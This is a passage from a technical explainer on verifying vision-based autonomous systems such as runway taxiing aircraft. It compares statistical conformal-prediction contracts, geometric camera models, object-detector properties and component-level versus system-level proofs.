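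Someone still has to show that the network keeps to the contract. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) do this statistically in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. In basic conformal prediction, the developer runs the system 1,500 times, records the largest estimation error in each run and sorts the 1,500 values in ascending order. With a probability of at least 95%, the largest error in a new run is no greater than the 1,426th value. This holds for any error distribution, provided the new run comes from the same conditions as the others.

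Geng, Waite and colleagues set separate limits on the network's errors for different regions of the state space, because the errors are larger in some regions than in others. They tested this on Mountain Car with blurred images. Over 90 steps, the possible positions had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method that sets limits by time. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2% of the time. The verification took 256 hours, about five times as long as the other method took.

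This guarantee is weaker than the runway proof in one respect, because it holds for 95% of randomly chosen runs rather than for every starting state. A limit that holds with 99.99% probability needs at least 9,999 runs, and all of them become poor evidence if the aircraft moves to another airport. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this last problem by combining verification with validation in the environment where the system will operate.

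### Geometric camera models

If the scene is simple enough, geometry can provide the missing formula. The formula that gives the pixel row of a point on the runway has a sideways counterpart, here for the same 512-pixel camera:

columns from the centre = 443 × (sideways distance) / (distance ahead)

A point on the runway edge 10 metres to the side and 50 metres ahead appears 89 columns from the image centre. Moving the aircraft 17 centimetres sideways shifts that point by about 1.5 columns. A verifier can bound such shifts for every position in a range.

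In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) build a mapping of this kind from states to images. They prove that the resulting sets contain every state the modelled system can reach. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses geometric models for the related task of estimating a camera's position and orientation.

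A geometric model can describe the lines on a runway, but not a wet patch or a hangar's shadow. Geng, Li and colleagues consider such models suitable for structured scenes such as runways and lanes, but not for unstructured ones.

| Approach | Replaces the camera with | The proof covers | Needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | A trained network | Every image the generator can make | That real images are among them, or close enough |
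| Statistical contract | A limit on estimation error | Runs in which the error stays within the limit | That future runs resemble the recorded ones |
| Geometric model | Formulas for the scene and lens | Every position and scene in the model | That the formulas describe the real scene and camera |

Geometry seems the best starting point for a runway with clear markings because engineers can inspect each assumption. A contract suits cases where the controller is well understood but the images are not.

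### A property for an object detector

A taxiing aircraft also has to notice vehicles and other aircraft. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark based on YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network inside. It takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, divides it into 13 × 13 grid cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 845 boxes in total. With *t* for the confidence threshold and *c* for the correct class, the property is roughly:

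for every *x*′ in the ball, there is a box with confidence above *t* and class *c*

The box may be a different one for each *x*′. A counterexample is an image for which all 845 boxes fail.

This property applies to the network's raw output, which a detector then processes. The detector usually compares overlapping boxes and keeps only the most confident one. If a well-placed box around a truck has a score of 0.6 and a badly placed box that overlaps it has 0.7, the detector discards the well-placed box even though the property holds.

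The property also does not prevent false detections. A network that reported a truck in every grid cell would pass every test involving trucks, but it would keep the aircraft from ever moving.

The description also doesn't specify how accurately the box must be placed, which matters if the system uses the box to estimate distance. Suppose this small camera is level, has a 60-degree view and sits 1.5 metres above flat ground. The base of a truck 30 metres away then appears 2.25 pixel rows below the horizon. If the lower edge of the box moves up by one row, the estimated distance becomes 54 metres. A complete property would have to cover box position, box selection and, if the system tracks objects over time, the sequence of images.

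### System proofs and component proofs

Given these gaps, an assessor might ask whether to trust proofs about isolated networks at all. Katz and colleagues point out that pixel noise does not capture skid marks or changes in lighting, and Estornell and colleagues criticise pixel balls for similar reasons. Sasaki and colleagues note that most verification research still concerns networks in isolation. On the strictest view, only a property of the whole system, such as the aircraft staying on the runway, counts.

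The opposing argument is that nobody can verify a large system without specifications for its parts. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* argues that with such specifications, engineers can design and test modules separately and prove that each meets its specification if the others meet theirs. If a supplier replaces the controller, the specification for the camera and network can stay the same.

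In practice, the system-only view needs a faithful model of every stage, including the camera, and tools that can handle all the stages together. A change to the lens or the runway lighting would also mean redoing the verification. The component view needs a contract strong enough to imply safety, evidence that the network meets it on the images it will receive, and a proof that the parts work together. A pixel-ball property fails as a contract because it limits how much an estimate can change but not how wrong it can be.

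But a pixel-ball property can strengthen a system-level proof. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) suggests treating a synthetic image as equivalent to a real one only if they differ by less than the network's local robustness bound. The same idea could extend the runway result. Suppose every real image is within a distance of 0.5 of an image the generator can draw for the same state, and a verifier proves that the steering angle changes by at most 3 degrees per unit of distance. The steering angle on a real image is then within 1.5 degrees of an angle covered by the closed-loop proof. If the proof still holds after we widen every range of steering angles by 1.5 degrees at each end, it covers the real images too.

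The argument should therefore be built as the component side proposes, but its conclusion should be the system side's claim. The 0.5 is the hardest number to justify in this example, because it has to hold for every image the camera will deliver, and Katz and colleagues measured such distances only for simulator images. Conformal prediction could provide a limit from real taxi runs, but the conclusion would then hold only with a stated probability and only for similar runs.
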